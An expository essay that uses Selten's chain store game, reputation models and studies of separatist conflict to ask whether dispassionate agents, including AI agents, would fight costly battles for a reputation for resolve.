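# Whether AI agents without pride or honor would still fight for reputation

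## The question and how it can be tested

People and states often fight over small stakes so that others will not think them weak. Fighting for reputation means giving up more in a dispute than the stake is worth in order to change what others expect in later disputes. One common explanation is psychological, that people fight out of pride, honor and the fear of humiliation. The other is strategic, that anyone who deals with many counterparts can gain by fighting one of them in view of the rest, whatever he feels about it. The two explanations are hard to separate in people. The difference matters for artificial agents, which may have no pride at all, because they could still fight for reputation if the strategic explanation is right.

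On 12 May 1975, less than two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian communist forces seized the *Mayaguez*, an American container ship with about 39 people aboard. President Gerald Ford met his National Security Council the same day. The Cambodians had recently seized and released a Panamanian and a Philippine ship, so waiting might have been enough to get the *Mayaguez* back. *Minutes, NSC Meeting, 5/12/75* (Smyser, 1975) records that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger saw two problems, the return of the ship and the way the United States looked. He warned against negotiating: "even if we get the ship back, it is not to our advantage". Vice President Nelson Rockefeller called the seizure a test case that South Korea would judge, and said, "If we do not respond violently, we will get nibbled to death." American forces attacked three days later.

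Rockefeller's remark closely matches the strategic explanation, that the ship matters less than the seizures that might follow. But a psychological explanation fits equally well. Earlier that day, according to the Daily Herald's report on the declassified minutes, Kissinger had told his staff that "you damned well cannot let Cambodia capture a ship" and do nothing. Perhaps men who had just lost a war would have wanted to hit back even with nobody watching. The minutes don't show which explanation is right, because a leader with wounded pride has every reason to talk about deterrence, and a calculating leader may find it useful to sound angry.

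### Terms

A reputation for resolve is what others believe about an actor's willingness to bear costs rather than give way. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), a review of the political science, ties this reputation to a particular class of disputes. Others may expect a government to fight for its territory but give way over a tariff. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) defines resolve as the probability that a state will use force once it is in a crisis. This differs from belligerence, because a weak state may avoid nearly every dispute and still be very unlikely to back down in the few it enters.

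An honor motive means valuing standing firm, or hating humiliation, for its own sake. In the case of states, these feelings belong to the people who run them. *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security* (2013), an essay on the London School of Economics blog, traces the quest for honor and standing to a universal drive for self-esteem and argues that leaders project this need onto their countries.

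The strategic structure of a situation is the set of features that reward fighting for reputation: many or repeated disputes, conduct that others see, and doubt about how tough the actor is. A reputation has no use if no further disputes are coming. A fight that nobody sees doesn't change anyone's opinion of the actor, and if everyone already knows exactly how tough the actor is, another fight will normally teach them nothing.

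A dispassionate agent values only outcomes, not honor. It may still want a reputation for resolve, in the way a firm wants a good credit rating.

A little notation helps here. Let *c* be the cost of fighting and *v* what the actor expects to win in the present dispute by fighting instead of yielding. Let *r* be what it expects to gain in later disputes because the fight changes others' beliefs, and *h* what standing firm is worth to it for its own sake. The actor fights if

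*v* + *r* + *h* > *c*.

When the stake is trivial, *v* is smaller than *c*, so an agent fights only if something else makes up the difference. That is *r* in the strategic explanation and *h* in the psychological one. A dispassionate agent has an *h* of zero by definition, so it fights over a trivial stake only if *r* > *c* − *v*. Dafoe and colleagues state much the same condition without mentioning feelings. They write that an actor can make a reputation credible, with no authority above the parties, if the future benefits sufficiently exceed the present cost of upholding it and if failing to uphold it would damage it.

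### Hobbes and Schelling

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave three causes of quarrel. Competition makes men fight for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. When they fight for reputation, they fight over "trifles, as a word, a smile, a different opinion". *Hobbes on Civil Conversation* (Skinner, 2018) reads the three causes as elements of human nature, which puts Hobbes on the psychological side. But Hobbes also considered onlookers. He wrote that a man who meets contempt tries to extort a higher value from those who slight him by harming them, "and from others, by the example". He also thought that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that neighbours who would gladly live within modest bounds must then extend their own power to survive, even if they have no thirst for glory themselves.

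In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling made the strategic case for fighting over reputation. Dafoe quotes his claim that face, meaning a state's reputation for action, is "one of the few things worth fighting over". Earlier writers on bargaining had noticed that negotiators sometimes take public positions from which retreat is painful. According to an essay on the website War on the Rocks, they attributed this to error or emotion. Schelling treated it as a tactic, because an actor that makes its own retreat more painful gives the other side a reason to retreat first.

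Counting wars does not show whether states fight for reputation out of pride and honor or for practical reasons. Dafoe cites a study by the political scientist Ned Lebow, who judged that standing or revenge was the prime motive in 73 of 94 wars. But a government might want high standing for entirely practical reasons, because other states defer to a state that has it when interests clash.

### Three tests

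Since motives are hidden, it is better to vary one thing at a time and watch what the actors do. There are three ways to do this. The two explanations, each taken alone, lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the honor motive drives the fighting | If strategic structure drives the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Change the structure, hold the disposition fixed | The actor fights about as often whether few or many disputes lie ahead | The actor fights more when more disputes lie ahead |
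| Change the disposition, hold the structure fixed | Actors with a stronger honor motive fight more | Actors in the same position fight alike |
| Remove the disposition | Fighting over trifles stops | Fighting over trifles goes on while the structure remains, and stops without it |

When a test changes the structure, it matters which part changes. Adding onlookers is a poor choice because humiliation also hurts more in public, so both a proud actor and a calculating one would become firmer. Changing the number of disputes still to come separates pride from calculation better. Dafoe compared leaders early in their time in office with the same leaders later on. A new leader has a less settled reputation and more years in which to use it, so *r* should be larger while the person stays the same. Dafoe found the pattern his theory predicts, with relatively large effects, and tested it against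 several rival explanations. Some doubt remains about whether the person does stay the same, because a new leader may feel a stronger need to prove himself, which would be a form of pride.

Dafoe and Devin Caughey made the opposite comparison, between leaders with different dispositions in the same structure. They compared American presidents from the South, where a culture of honor puts more weight on a man's reputation for resolve, with presidents from elsewhere. All of them held the same office in the same country, but opponents may know how much a president cares about his reputation. If they do, they will challenge a proud president less often, so his situation will differ as well as his temperament. Dafoe therefore made two sets of predictions, one for a difference in concern for reputation that opponents cannot see and one for a difference that everybody knows about.

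Researchers cannot remove pride and honor from human beings, but they can easily leave them out of a mathematical model, where an agent has only the preferences its author wrote down. A single agent without pride or honor that fights for reputation would show that honor is not necessary for this behavior, though it would not explain what moved Ford and Kissinger. The test also depends on confirming that the agent lacks these dispositions. Their absence is obvious in a formula but much less so in a language model, which learned from human writing that often discusses honor and humiliation.

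### Why both explanations can be true

The predictions in the table are for pure cases, and there is no reason to expect human beings to be pure cases. Suppose that a fight would bring losses of 10 over a stake worth 2. If fighting would also bring gains of 5 in later disputes, a dispassionate agent gives way, since 2 + 5 is less than 10, but a leader who values standing firm at another 4 fights. If the later gains are 9, both fight. In this example, the reason to fight comes from the structure of the situation, and the actor's psychology determines how readily it acts on that reason and how long it holds out as losses mount. Comparing structures and comparing dispositions would both show an effect, and neither finding would count against the other.

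Dafoe and colleagues make a related complaint about the debate over how observers judge an actor's reputation. They argue that scholars set rational and psychological accounts against each other without specifying either precisely enough for the two to make different predictions.

The terms *r* and *h* are not independent either. If others know that an actor hates backing down, they will believe its threats, so an honor motive can serve as a means of commitment. Convention also matters because it determines which disputes count as tests. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku islands, which Japan and China both claim. Leaving the islands undefended would damage the United States' reputation if China or anyone else thought the American commitment to Japan covered them, but would do little damage if nobody thought so. An agent with no feelings would have to take such conventions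 into account just as a proud one would.

Some apparent stubbornness may also come from each side's expectations about the other. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* argues that when one side comes to believe the other is more resolved, its own resolve may fall, and the other side, expecting this, may become firmer still. A dispassionate agent could follow every step of that reasoning. In a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", beliefs about the other side's beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the effect of a reputation for resolve, though the figure may differ in a real crisis.

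### Readiness to fight, and fights

An actor can be very ready to fight and still rarely do it. Hobbes defined war as the "known disposition" to fight, and peace as any time without it. He compared war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. He wrote that kings are always jealous of one another, and he called their guns on the frontier and their spies on their neighbours "a posture of war".

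The distinction matters for all three tests, because when a reputation for resolve works perfectly, challengers believe the threat and stay away, leaving no fights to count. Dafoe's models of escalation show that simply counting disputes can mislead. An actor who cares more about reputation is less likely to back down once a dispute has put its reputation at stake. Opponents who foresee this pick fewer quarrels with it, and those who still do are tougher. The actor is less willing to bluff, since a failed bluff now does it more harm, but it can also expect opponents to yield. Its greater concern for reputation may therefore make it start more disputes, fewer, or the same number. The clear prediction is that such an actor is more likely to escalate once a dispute has begun.

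An experimenter studying readiness to fight should look at how an actor responds when challenged, and treat the number of challenges as a separate matter. The harm comes from fights that leave all parties worse off than a settlement available to them. Readiness can prevent such fights by deterring challengers, but can also make them worse when deterrence fails.

### What hangs on the answer for AI agents

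Agents without pride are safe from conflict over reputation if pride causes it, but not if the structure of the situation does. In the second case, making the agents calmer or more rational will not help.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes AI agents from different providers that buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate agreements, and it warns that individually rational behavior among them can produce conflict. Agents that feel no anger could also fight for reasons other than reputation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries that both want a holy site they cannot divide. A lottery would be less destructive than a war, but the loser has no reason to accept the result unless the countries can bind themselves to it beforehand.

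It seems possible to build a capable agent without honor. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could do all the work it needs to do without anything like the human sense of honor. The page is about the honor that makes people keep promises, but the standard explanation it gives for that honor is also relevant to resolve: people deal with each other repeatedly, and a good reputation benefits them. If the feeling arose because of those benefits, a good reputation would still benefit an agent that lacked the feeling.

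In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might also differ from humans in being able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, in disputes ranging from algorithmic trading to diplomacy. An agent that can prove what it will do has less need to demonstrate it by fighting.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. A developer would address pride by changing the agent's dispositions in training. Addressing structure requires changing the conditions under which agents interact, such as who sees a dispute and how often the same parties meet again. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that a platform's designer may have little control over the agents' underlying objectives. Such a designer may only be able to change the structure.

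## The chain store: an incumbent with no feelings and many challengers

The simplest case of an agent without pride is an incumbent in a mathematical model. The standard model comes with a story about shops, which the German economist Reinhard Selten published in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). Selten warned readers that the story was only a convenient way to describe a game, not a model of a real market.

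### Selten's game

A chain store, the incumbent, has a branch in each of several towns. In each town one local merchant, the challenger, decides whether to open a rival shop. The challengers decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. A challenger who stays out gets 0 and leaves the incumbent a profit of *v*. If the challenger enters, the incumbent can either give way, which leaves it with 0 and the challenger with *k*, or fight a price war, which costs the incumbent *x* and the challenger *c*. All four letters are positive amounts. A price war is a costly conflict, since both sides would do better if the incumbent gave way.

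The incumbent is a dispassionate agent that wants only the largest total profit over all the towns. A price war gains the incumbent nothing in the town where it happens, so the incumbent will fight only if the later gains are greater than *x*.

Suppose first that everyone knows the incumbent is normal, meaning that it would give way if only the present town counted. In the last town there is no later challenger to deter, so the incumbent prefers 0 to a loss of *x* and gives way. The last challenger foresees this and enters. In the next-to-last town, a price war would cost *x* and could not deter the last challenger, who will enter anyway. So the incumbent gives way there too, and the next-to-last challenger enters. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. It shows that an incumbent known by everyone to be normal never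 fights in a finite series of towns, however long.

Selten's version had 20 towns. The incumbent earned 5 in a town where nobody challenged it, 2 where it gave way and 0 where it fought. A challenger got 1 by staying out, 2 if it entered and the incumbent gave way, and 0 if the incumbent fought. (In the letters above, *v* is 3, *x* is 2, and *k* and *c* are both 1.) Backward induction gives the incumbent 2 in every town, or 40 altogether. Suppose instead that it planned to fight any challenger in the first 17 towns and give way only in the last three. If that kept the first 17 challengers out, it would earn 91. Even if it had to fight ten of them, it would still earn 41, provided the other seven then stayed out.

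The threat in this plan isn't believable. If every challenger expected a fight, they would all stay out, and the threat would cost the incumbent nothing. But once a challenger has entered, fighting only loses the incumbent money unless it changes what later challengers do, and the induction shows that it can't.

Selten found the induction valid but did not believe it described how people behave. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him as writing that in the role of the chain store "I would follow deterrence theory", meaning he would fight the early challengers. He had presented the game to mathematically trained people, and his impression was that they accept the logic but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

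Selten's explanation was psychological, though it had nothing to do with honor. *The Chain Store Paradox* proposes that people make decisions on three levels, which he called routine, imagination and reasoning, and that someone who has found the solution by reasoning may still act on one of the other two. The dispute between psychological and strategic explanations therefore goes back to the first paper on the game. If Selten was right, a dispassionate agent with unlimited reasoning ability would let all 20 challengers in.

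### A small doubt

The first replies to Selten questioned the game instead of the players. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players in such games should put probabilities on each other's later choices and decide accordingly. He blamed the paradox on the assumption that everybody has complete information, but he did not solve a game without that assumption. His method also left the analyst to guess how challengers would respond to an early fight.

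Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, supplied the missing analysis. In both papers, the challengers are slightly unsure what kind of incumbent they face. It is probably normal, with the payoffs above, but there is a small probability that it is a tough type, which always fights when challenged. Only the incumbent knows its type. The prior is the probability that challengers give to the tough type before they have seen anything.

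A normal incumbent can now gain by imitating the tough type. To see how much, we can again work backward from the last town, where only the tough type would fight. A challenger who thinks the incumbent is tough with probability *p* expects to get (1 − *p*)*k* − *pc* from entering, which is negative if *p* is above *k*/(*c* + *k*). This fraction, *q*, is the probability of a fight at which entering breaks even.

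In the next-to-last town, a normal incumbent that gives way reveals that it is normal, and the last challenger enters. If it fights, it may keep the last challenger out. If *p* is below *q*, the normal incumbent can't always fight in equilibrium, because then both types would fight, the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would enter, and the normal incumbent would have lost *x* for no return. It can't always give way either. Any fight would then prove that the incumbent was tough, so a normal one could fight, losing *x*, to gain *v* in the last town, which is worthwhile if *v* is greater than *x*.

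So it fights some of the time. It does so exactly often enough that, after a fight, the last challenger gives the tough type a probability of *q* and is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the challenger's belief after a fight is *p* divided by the total chance of a fight, so the total chance has to be *p*/*q*. The next-to-last challenger can work this out as well, and stays out if *p*/*q* is greater than *q*, which is to say if *p* is greater than *q*². One town further back the same steps give *q*³. With *n* challengers left, counting the one who is now deciding, challengers stay out while

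*p* > (*k*/(*c* + *k*))ⁿ.

The right-hand side shrinks very fast as the number of remaining challengers grows. If a challenger stands to gain as much as it stands to lose, then *k* = *c* and *q* is 1/2. A prior of 0.001 then deters entry while ten or more challengers remain, because one half to the tenth power is 1/1024, and a prior of one in a billion deters entry while thirty or more remain. The series has to be longer if entering is more tempting. When the possible gain is three times the possible loss, a prior of 0.001 deters entry only while at least 25 challengers remain.

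The next table shows how the outcome of the first challenge depends on the number of challengers left, when the prior is 0.1 and *k* = *c*.

| Challengers left | What the challenger does | Chance that a normal incumbent would fight | Total chance of a fight if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Stays out | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Stays out | 7/9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Enters | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Enters | 1/9 | 0.2 |
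| 1 | Enters | 0 | 0.1 |

With three challengers left, for example, the cutoff is 1/8, or 0.125. The prior of 0.1 is below the cutoff, so the challenger enters. The total chance of a fight is 0.1 divided by 1/4, or 0.4. The tough type accounts for 0.1 of this. The normal type, which has probability 0.9, must account for the other 0.3, so it fights one time in three.

The incumbent has the same payoffs and the same lack of feeling in every row. Its readiness to fight rises from zero to certainty only because more challengers lie ahead. The strategic explanation predicts this result for a test that changes the structure and holds the disposition fixed.

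In Selten's series of 20 towns, a prior of 0.1 keeps out the first 17 challengers. On average a normal incumbent does no better in the last three towns than it would by giving way, so it earns 91 in all. That is what Selten's rough plan of fighting in 17 towns and giving way in three would have earned, and the incumbent gets there without any limits on its reasoning. (Any prior between 1/16 and 1/8 has the same effect.)

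### How much the result depends on the details

The cutoff does not depend on the incumbent's payoffs. As long as *v* is greater than *x*, those payoffs affect only the probability that an indifferent challenger stays out, which is *x*/*v*. Kreps and Wilson found that if *v* is smaller than *x*, play near the end becomes more complicated, but early challengers still stay out if the series is long enough.

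Impatience matters more. Suppose the incumbent values profit in each town at a fraction δ of the same profit in the previous town. If δ is below *x*/(*x* + *v*), which is 0.4 in Selten's numbers, a normal incumbent gives way to the first challenger who enters. If δ is above *x*/*v*, or about 0.67, the cutoffs are the same as for a perfectly patient incumbent.

The result also needs an assumption about how challengers interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two challengers and a prior of 2/3 in which even the tough type gives way to the first challenger, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. The rules of probability allow this belief because the first challenger never meets a fight in that equilibrium, so there is no evidence to contradict it. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that a fight never makes the incumbent look weaker.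 This assumption is surely reasonable for price wars, but the payoffs alone do not guarantee it.

In the model, an incumbent also loses its reputation if it gives way even once, because every later challenger then knows that it is normal and enters. Kreps and Wilson concede that they "loaded the deck" by making reputation so fragile, since an incumbent has more reason to fight for a reputation that is easy to lose. A normal incumbent would have less reason to fight each time if challengers forgave an occasional retreat.

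### Where the tough type comes from

The normal incumbent in this model is ready to fight even though it has no honor motive. But the result still depends on the possibility of honor, because challengers must think the incumbent *might* be the sort that always fights. If the prior probability of that sort is zero, and everybody knows this, Selten's argument applies again and everyone enters. In a very long series, a normal incumbent's average profit per town is close to *v* for any prior above zero, however small, but drops to 0 when the prior is exactly zero.

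The obvious reason to believe in a tough type is that some people do enjoy fighting or hate to give way. Kreps and Wilson suggest that the tough incumbent may be one "who enjoys being tough". On this reading, dispassionate incumbents profit from the existence of proud ones, and imitating them might not work if nobody had ever fought for honor.

Unusual payoffs could create the same doubt. A firm's costs might be so low that it profits from a price war, and rivals who can't see its accounts can't rule this out. An incumbent has reason to encourage this suspicion. In earlier theories of entry deterrence, a firm built extra capacity so that fighting would really be its best response. Kreps and Wilson point out that a firm facing many challengers only needs to make fighting possible, and perhaps make it look more likely to be profitable.

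Fixed instructions could also make an incumbent tough. The tough types in Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting* are automatons that put maximum effort into every battle, without any motive. A manager with standing orders never to cut a deal would look the same from outside, and so would a bargaining program whose operator had told it never to concede. It makes no difference to a challenger whether an incumbent refuses to give way out of pride or because of its instructions.

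Long (2015), in *Better Feared than Loved*, assumes a small chance that soldiers attack because their general's orders went astray or because they ignored them, and mentions the charge of the Light Brigade. He needs this assumption so that observers can make sense of a fight that neither side meant to start. In the chain store game, though, a single accident would not support a reputation, since a price war that began by mistake in one town is no reason to expect one in the next. A permanent defect that made an agent fight whenever someone challenged it would support a reputation just as well as a temper would.

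Deterrence can work even when every challenger knows that the incumbent is normal, an observation Kreps and Wilson credit to Paul Milgrom. If challengers are unsure whether the others know it too, each can fear that the incumbent will fight to impress the others, and so each stays out. Selten's result returns only if the incumbent's type is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for real life, and most actual disputes do seem to leave room for some doubt of this kind. The doubt can vary in strength, however, and *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) shows that deterrence can fail even in very long series when sufficiently informative public signals about the incumbent's type keep arriving.

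Kreps and Wilson raise a more serious objection to their own work. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tough type can change everything, then a one-in-a-thousand chance of some other odd type might change everything in another direction. They suspected, but had not proved, that an analyst could get almost any behavior out of a long game by choosing the small doubt cleverly. Reputations for benevolence arise in much the same way as reputations for toughness. So the model shows only that dispassionate agents in a long series will be ready to fight if the stubborn type people have in mind is a fighter, and game theory can't determine which stubborn types people have in mind. Among humans the fighter is easy to imagine, largely because of pride. For unfamiliar kinds of agents, we would have to find out what their counterparts suspect.

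### A series with no end

Backward induction has to start from a last dispute. If there is always a good chance of another dispute, there is no last one to start from, and fighting to deter later challengers can make sense even if nobody believes the incumbent might be a tough type.

Suppose that challengers stay out as long as the incumbent has fought every challenge so far, and that they all enter once it has given way. Let δ now be the chance that another town follows. (Impatience has the same effect on the calculation.) A challenged incumbent can give way and earn nothing from then on, or it can lose *x* now and collect *v* in every later town, which is worth δ*v*/(1 − δ) on average. Fighting is better if δ is greater than *x*/(*x* + *v*). With Selten's payoffs, the chance of another town must be above 40 percent. Above that threshold, the incumbent will fight if challenged even if everyone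 knows that it is normal, and knows that everyone knows it. In this version of the game, the strategic explanation doesn't require the incumbent to have honor or the challengers to suspect that it does.

An endless game, however, has many equilibria. In another, equally consistent one, every challenger enters and the incumbent always gives way, because fighting is pointless if challengers will ignore it. Kreps and Wilson say that this multiplicity "plagues" the theory of endlessly repeated games. The game's structure alone therefore makes fighting for reputation possible, but not the only reasonable course.

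Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a sufficiently patient player who meets an endless series of short-lived opponents has a guaranteed minimum payoff in every equilibrium, close to what it would earn by publicly committing to its best fixed action before play began. This holds as long as opponents see at least a slight chance that the player is a type that always takes that action. The chain store's best fixed action is to fight every challenger, so its guaranteed minimum is close to *v* per town. This rules out the equilibrium in which everyone enters forever.

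Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, explain the idea with a firm that might be the honest kind, which always makes a good product. Customers who doubt the firm's quality and then find the product good must at least double their estimate that it is honest, so they can't go on doubting for long. The same reasoning works for price wars. A challenger enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than *q*, so if a fight follows, later challengers must multiply their belief in the tough type by at least 1/*q*. When *k* = *c*, the belief at least doubles. Starting from 0.001, it passes one half within nine fights, after which nobody enters, and an incumbent with an endless future can afford that many price wars.

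The theorem sets a minimum for profits, but it doesn't predict how many fights there will be or guarantee that a reputation will last forever. Dalkıran and Yüksel cite later work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, which found that when opponents see the player's actions only imperfectly, a reputation for behavior that doesn't suit the player's true type eventually wears away.

### When fights break out

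This readiness to fight leads to very little fighting. In Selten's 20 towns with a prior of 0.1, Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium produces on average about 0.54 price wars in the whole series, all in the last three towns. There would be no price wars if everyone knew whether the incumbent was normal or tough, because all 20 challengers would enter unopposed against a normal incumbent and none would enter against a tough one.

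The fights come late because a reputation loses value as fewer towns are left to protect. Eventually the challengers know that a normal incumbent might no longer think a price war worthwhile, and one of them enters the market.

Fights can last much longer when each side is unsure whether the other is tough. Kreps and Wilson also study an incumbent that meets a single challenger repeatedly, where the challenger too may be a tough type, one that gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. Both then have a reputation to protect. The first to give in reveals that it is normal and loses the rest of the series, so a normal incumbent and a normal challenger may keep hurting each other, each hoping the other will stop first. Kreps and Wilson compare this to the game of "chicken" and note that it can happen even when it is virtually certain from the start that both sides will lose in the short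 run.

Each side keeps fighting because the chance that the opponent is about to quit balances the losses from continuing. In the version where disputes follow one another without a pause, the incumbent loses *x* per unit of time while the fight lasts. If the challenger gives in with time *t* still to go, the incumbent gains *vt*. The incumbent is therefore willing to continue if the challenger gives in at a rate of *x*/(*vt*). When *t* is large, even a very small chance of surrender is enough to keep the incumbent fighting. The same holds for the challenger, with its own losses and gains. A long future therefore prolongs the fight, although it made for peace when reputation was one-sided.

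If we put Selten's payoffs into their formulas, with a prior of 0.1 that each side is tough, the challenger backs off at the beginning about 54 percent of the time. Otherwise a fight starts, and it may take up to nine-tenths of the period for any side that is only pretending to be tough to give up. Both sides may be normal, in which case they fight over which of them is tough even though neither is.

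Such a contest requires two parties that both expect to keep playing for a long time. Kreps and Wilson also consider an incumbent that meets a series of different challengers, who share one type and play once each. They find that the first challenger nearly always acts according to its true type, because it won't play again and so can't benefit from a false reputation. A normal incumbent may still fight the first few who enter, to discourage bluffing.

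Barbieri and Serena extend the two-sided case to any number of rivals, with turf wars, piracy and lawsuits in mind. The players compete for a prize worth 1 in each of a fixed number of periods. The player who exerts the most effort wins, and nobody gets their effort back, win or lose. Each player has a small probability of being an automaton that always exerts effort worth 1, the full value of the prize. If a player ever exerts less, the others know from then on that it is not an automaton.

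The amount of fighting in their model depends on how many players still look like automatons. If only one does, the others are discouraged, and total effort is lower than it would be without reputations. If several do, they fight fiercely, because the winner can get the prize and a chance to become the only feared player left. Their combined effort can be worth more than the prize. A calculating player can expect a profit only if it alone has a reputation, so when several compete, their effort earns them nothing on average. The contest may also end without a winner. The longer rivals keep fighting, the more they look like real automatons, until the danger of facing one makes the calculating players all stop at once and reveal themselves.

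Barbieri and Serena point to studies of gangs, which often lose money while they are at war with each other. The model fits that fact, but so does the honor motive, since gang members are generally thought to be proud. Still, the model implies that violence at a loss would not by itself be evidence of passion.

Long describes a different route to war, in which two parties live off a population that gives more support to whichever it finds more intimidating. A fight destroys what they could have shared at the time, but the tougher party is more likely to win, so the population learns something from the result. In one version, neither party knows its own toughness. The less feared party may then attack, because it has little to lose and a victory would show that the population had misjudged it.

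In the other version, each party knows its own strength, and the more feared party may be the one to attack. The audience expects a strong party to fight, so if peace continues, people conclude that this party is weak and take their support elsewhere. The party attacks to avoid that loss. Long calls this fighting to save face. From outside it would look much like wounded pride, but the parties in his model care only about their share. If the audience didn't see peace as a sign of weakness, they would not have this reason to attack.

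Long's audience is judging the ability to win, which isn't quite the same as resolve, since a weak army may accept losses that a strong one won't. But reputations for the two overlap in practice, because observers of a real fight rarely find out whether the winner was stronger or only more stubborn.

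## Governments facing many separatists, and laboratory players facing many rivals

A government with several ethnic minorities is in much the same position as Selten's chain store. Leaders in each region can see how it treats the others, and if it grants one region autonomy, the rest may ask for the same. The political scientist Barbara Walter thinks this is why disputes over self-determination so often turn into wars and so seldom end in compromise. In *Reputation and Civil War* (2009), she argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would bring heavy losses, rather than to keep the two territories.

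Bormann and Savun write in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* that Walter's theory applies when the features of strategic structure are present and the disputes resemble one another. The disputes must be similar because a group learns little from a concession to another group in a very different position.

If she is right, governments with many potential challengers should concede less than governments with few, even if their leaders are equally proud.

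### Walter's count of ethnic groups

Walter (2006) tested this in *Building Reputation* on separatist movements active between 1956 and 2002. For each movement, she recorded the most the government ever conceded: nothing, a reform that left territory alone (language rights, for example), territorial autonomy, or independence. She counted each ethnic group in the country as a potential challenger, assuming that any of them might one day make a separatist claim. Gaps in the data left her with 86 movements in 51 countries.

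Governments conceded less where there were more ethnic groups. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, reproduce her estimate of −0.10. In the statistical model, this means that each additional group lowers a government's underlying inclination to concede by a tenth of a standard deviation. A government with an even chance of conceding something would have about a 31 percent chance if the country had five more ethnic groups, and about a 16 percent chance if it had ten more. The estimate's standard error is 0.05, so the real effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

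Countries with many ethnic groups might concede less for other reasons, so Walter controlled for several of them: the economic, strategic and psychological value of the disputed land, the size of the army, the stability of the government, the level of democracy, the length of the dispute, how concentrated the separatist group was and whether it had ethnic kin across the border. Democracies conceded more. The economic and strategic value of the disputed land made no detectable difference, but governments conceded less when the land that *other* minorities occupied had more strategic value, as we'd expect if governments were thinking about later disputes.

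### Better data

The main result has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel made a new list of separatist movements and counted about 450 in the period Walter studied. Walter had included only 86, and violent movements were over-represented among them. Sambanis and colleagues also found many concessions that she had missed. For instance, she recorded none to the Nagas and the Tripuris in India, although the Nagas got their own state in 1963 and the Tripuris in 1972.

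Such errors were common. For 51 movements that appear in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59 percent of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues found none in only 4 percent. That share rose to only 16 percent when they counted just the concessions that governments had almost fully carried out.

When they put the corrected concessions into Walter's analysis, the estimate shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, or to −0.01 under the strict rule, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. They then ran a similar analysis on 101 movements from a random sample of their own. This estimate was slightly positive, and clearly positive under the strict rule, which means that governments with more ethnic groups conceded more. Walter's original result also depended heavily on India, the most ethnically diverse country in her data and the source of almost a tenth of her cases. Without India, her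 estimate falls by half and is no longer statistically significant.

So the 2006 result is weak evidence for the strategic explanation. But the reanalysis is not strong evidence against it, because the number of ethnic groups is a crude measure of how many disputes a government expects. Many groups never make a separatist claim. Sambanis and colleagues point out that independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Hawaii or Texas. They also note that a war against one movement uses up resources the government may need against the next, which the simple chain store model leaves out.

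Comparing countries is also difficult because their leaders may differ in pride as much as American presidents do. A very diverse country might also attract leaders who care passionately about national unity. If such a government refused to concede, we couldn't tell whether it was worried about encouraging other separatists or simply hated losing territory.

### Do rebellions spread after concessions?

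Walter's argument also depends on concessions having bad consequences. In a second article from 2006, she reported that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel after their government had made concessions to other groups. But according to Bormann and Savun, Erika Forsberg found in 2013 that between 1989 and 2004, groups were no more inclined toward violent conflict when other groups nearby had won their separatist demands. She tested only for violence, so her study doesn't show whether peaceful demands spread.

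Bormann and Savun tried to explain the disagreement. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013 and tested whether a group became more likely to start a civil war over territory after the government made a concession to another group. Granting autonomy raised the risk, but mainly when it followed fighting. They found no increase after peaceful concessions. The groups that responded had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. For them, the chance of a new war rose by a little over 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten years.

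These conditions could explain Forsberg's result. She did not separate excluded groups from the rest, and in Bormann and Savun's data autonomy concessions set off further rebellions mostly before 1990, earlier than nearly all the years she studied. Bormann and Savun's evidence is weaker for the difference between peaceful and post-war autonomy concessions, which is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction beforehand.

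India illustrates the pattern. In the 1950s, largely peaceful movements won states drawn along linguistic lines, and other linguistic groups then made similar demands without organized armed conflict. Jawaharlal Nehru's government made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements for autonomy spread across several northeastern states. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the central government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

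This does not fit the chain store model very well. In the model, an incumbent that gives way without a fight reveals that it is normal, so peaceful concessions should do the most damage. Bormann and Savun think that rebels copy whatever worked for others. A group that has watched peaceful protesters win autonomy has no obvious reason to start a war, but it may well start protesting. Since their study counts wars, it would miss protests that spread this way, and a government that wants to keep its territory might still fear them.

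They also found that further wars were more likely when a government defeated rebels and then granted them autonomy anyway. Winning is apparently not enough to preserve a government's reputation for resolve if the rebels still get what they wanted.

### Why a rare event can still deter

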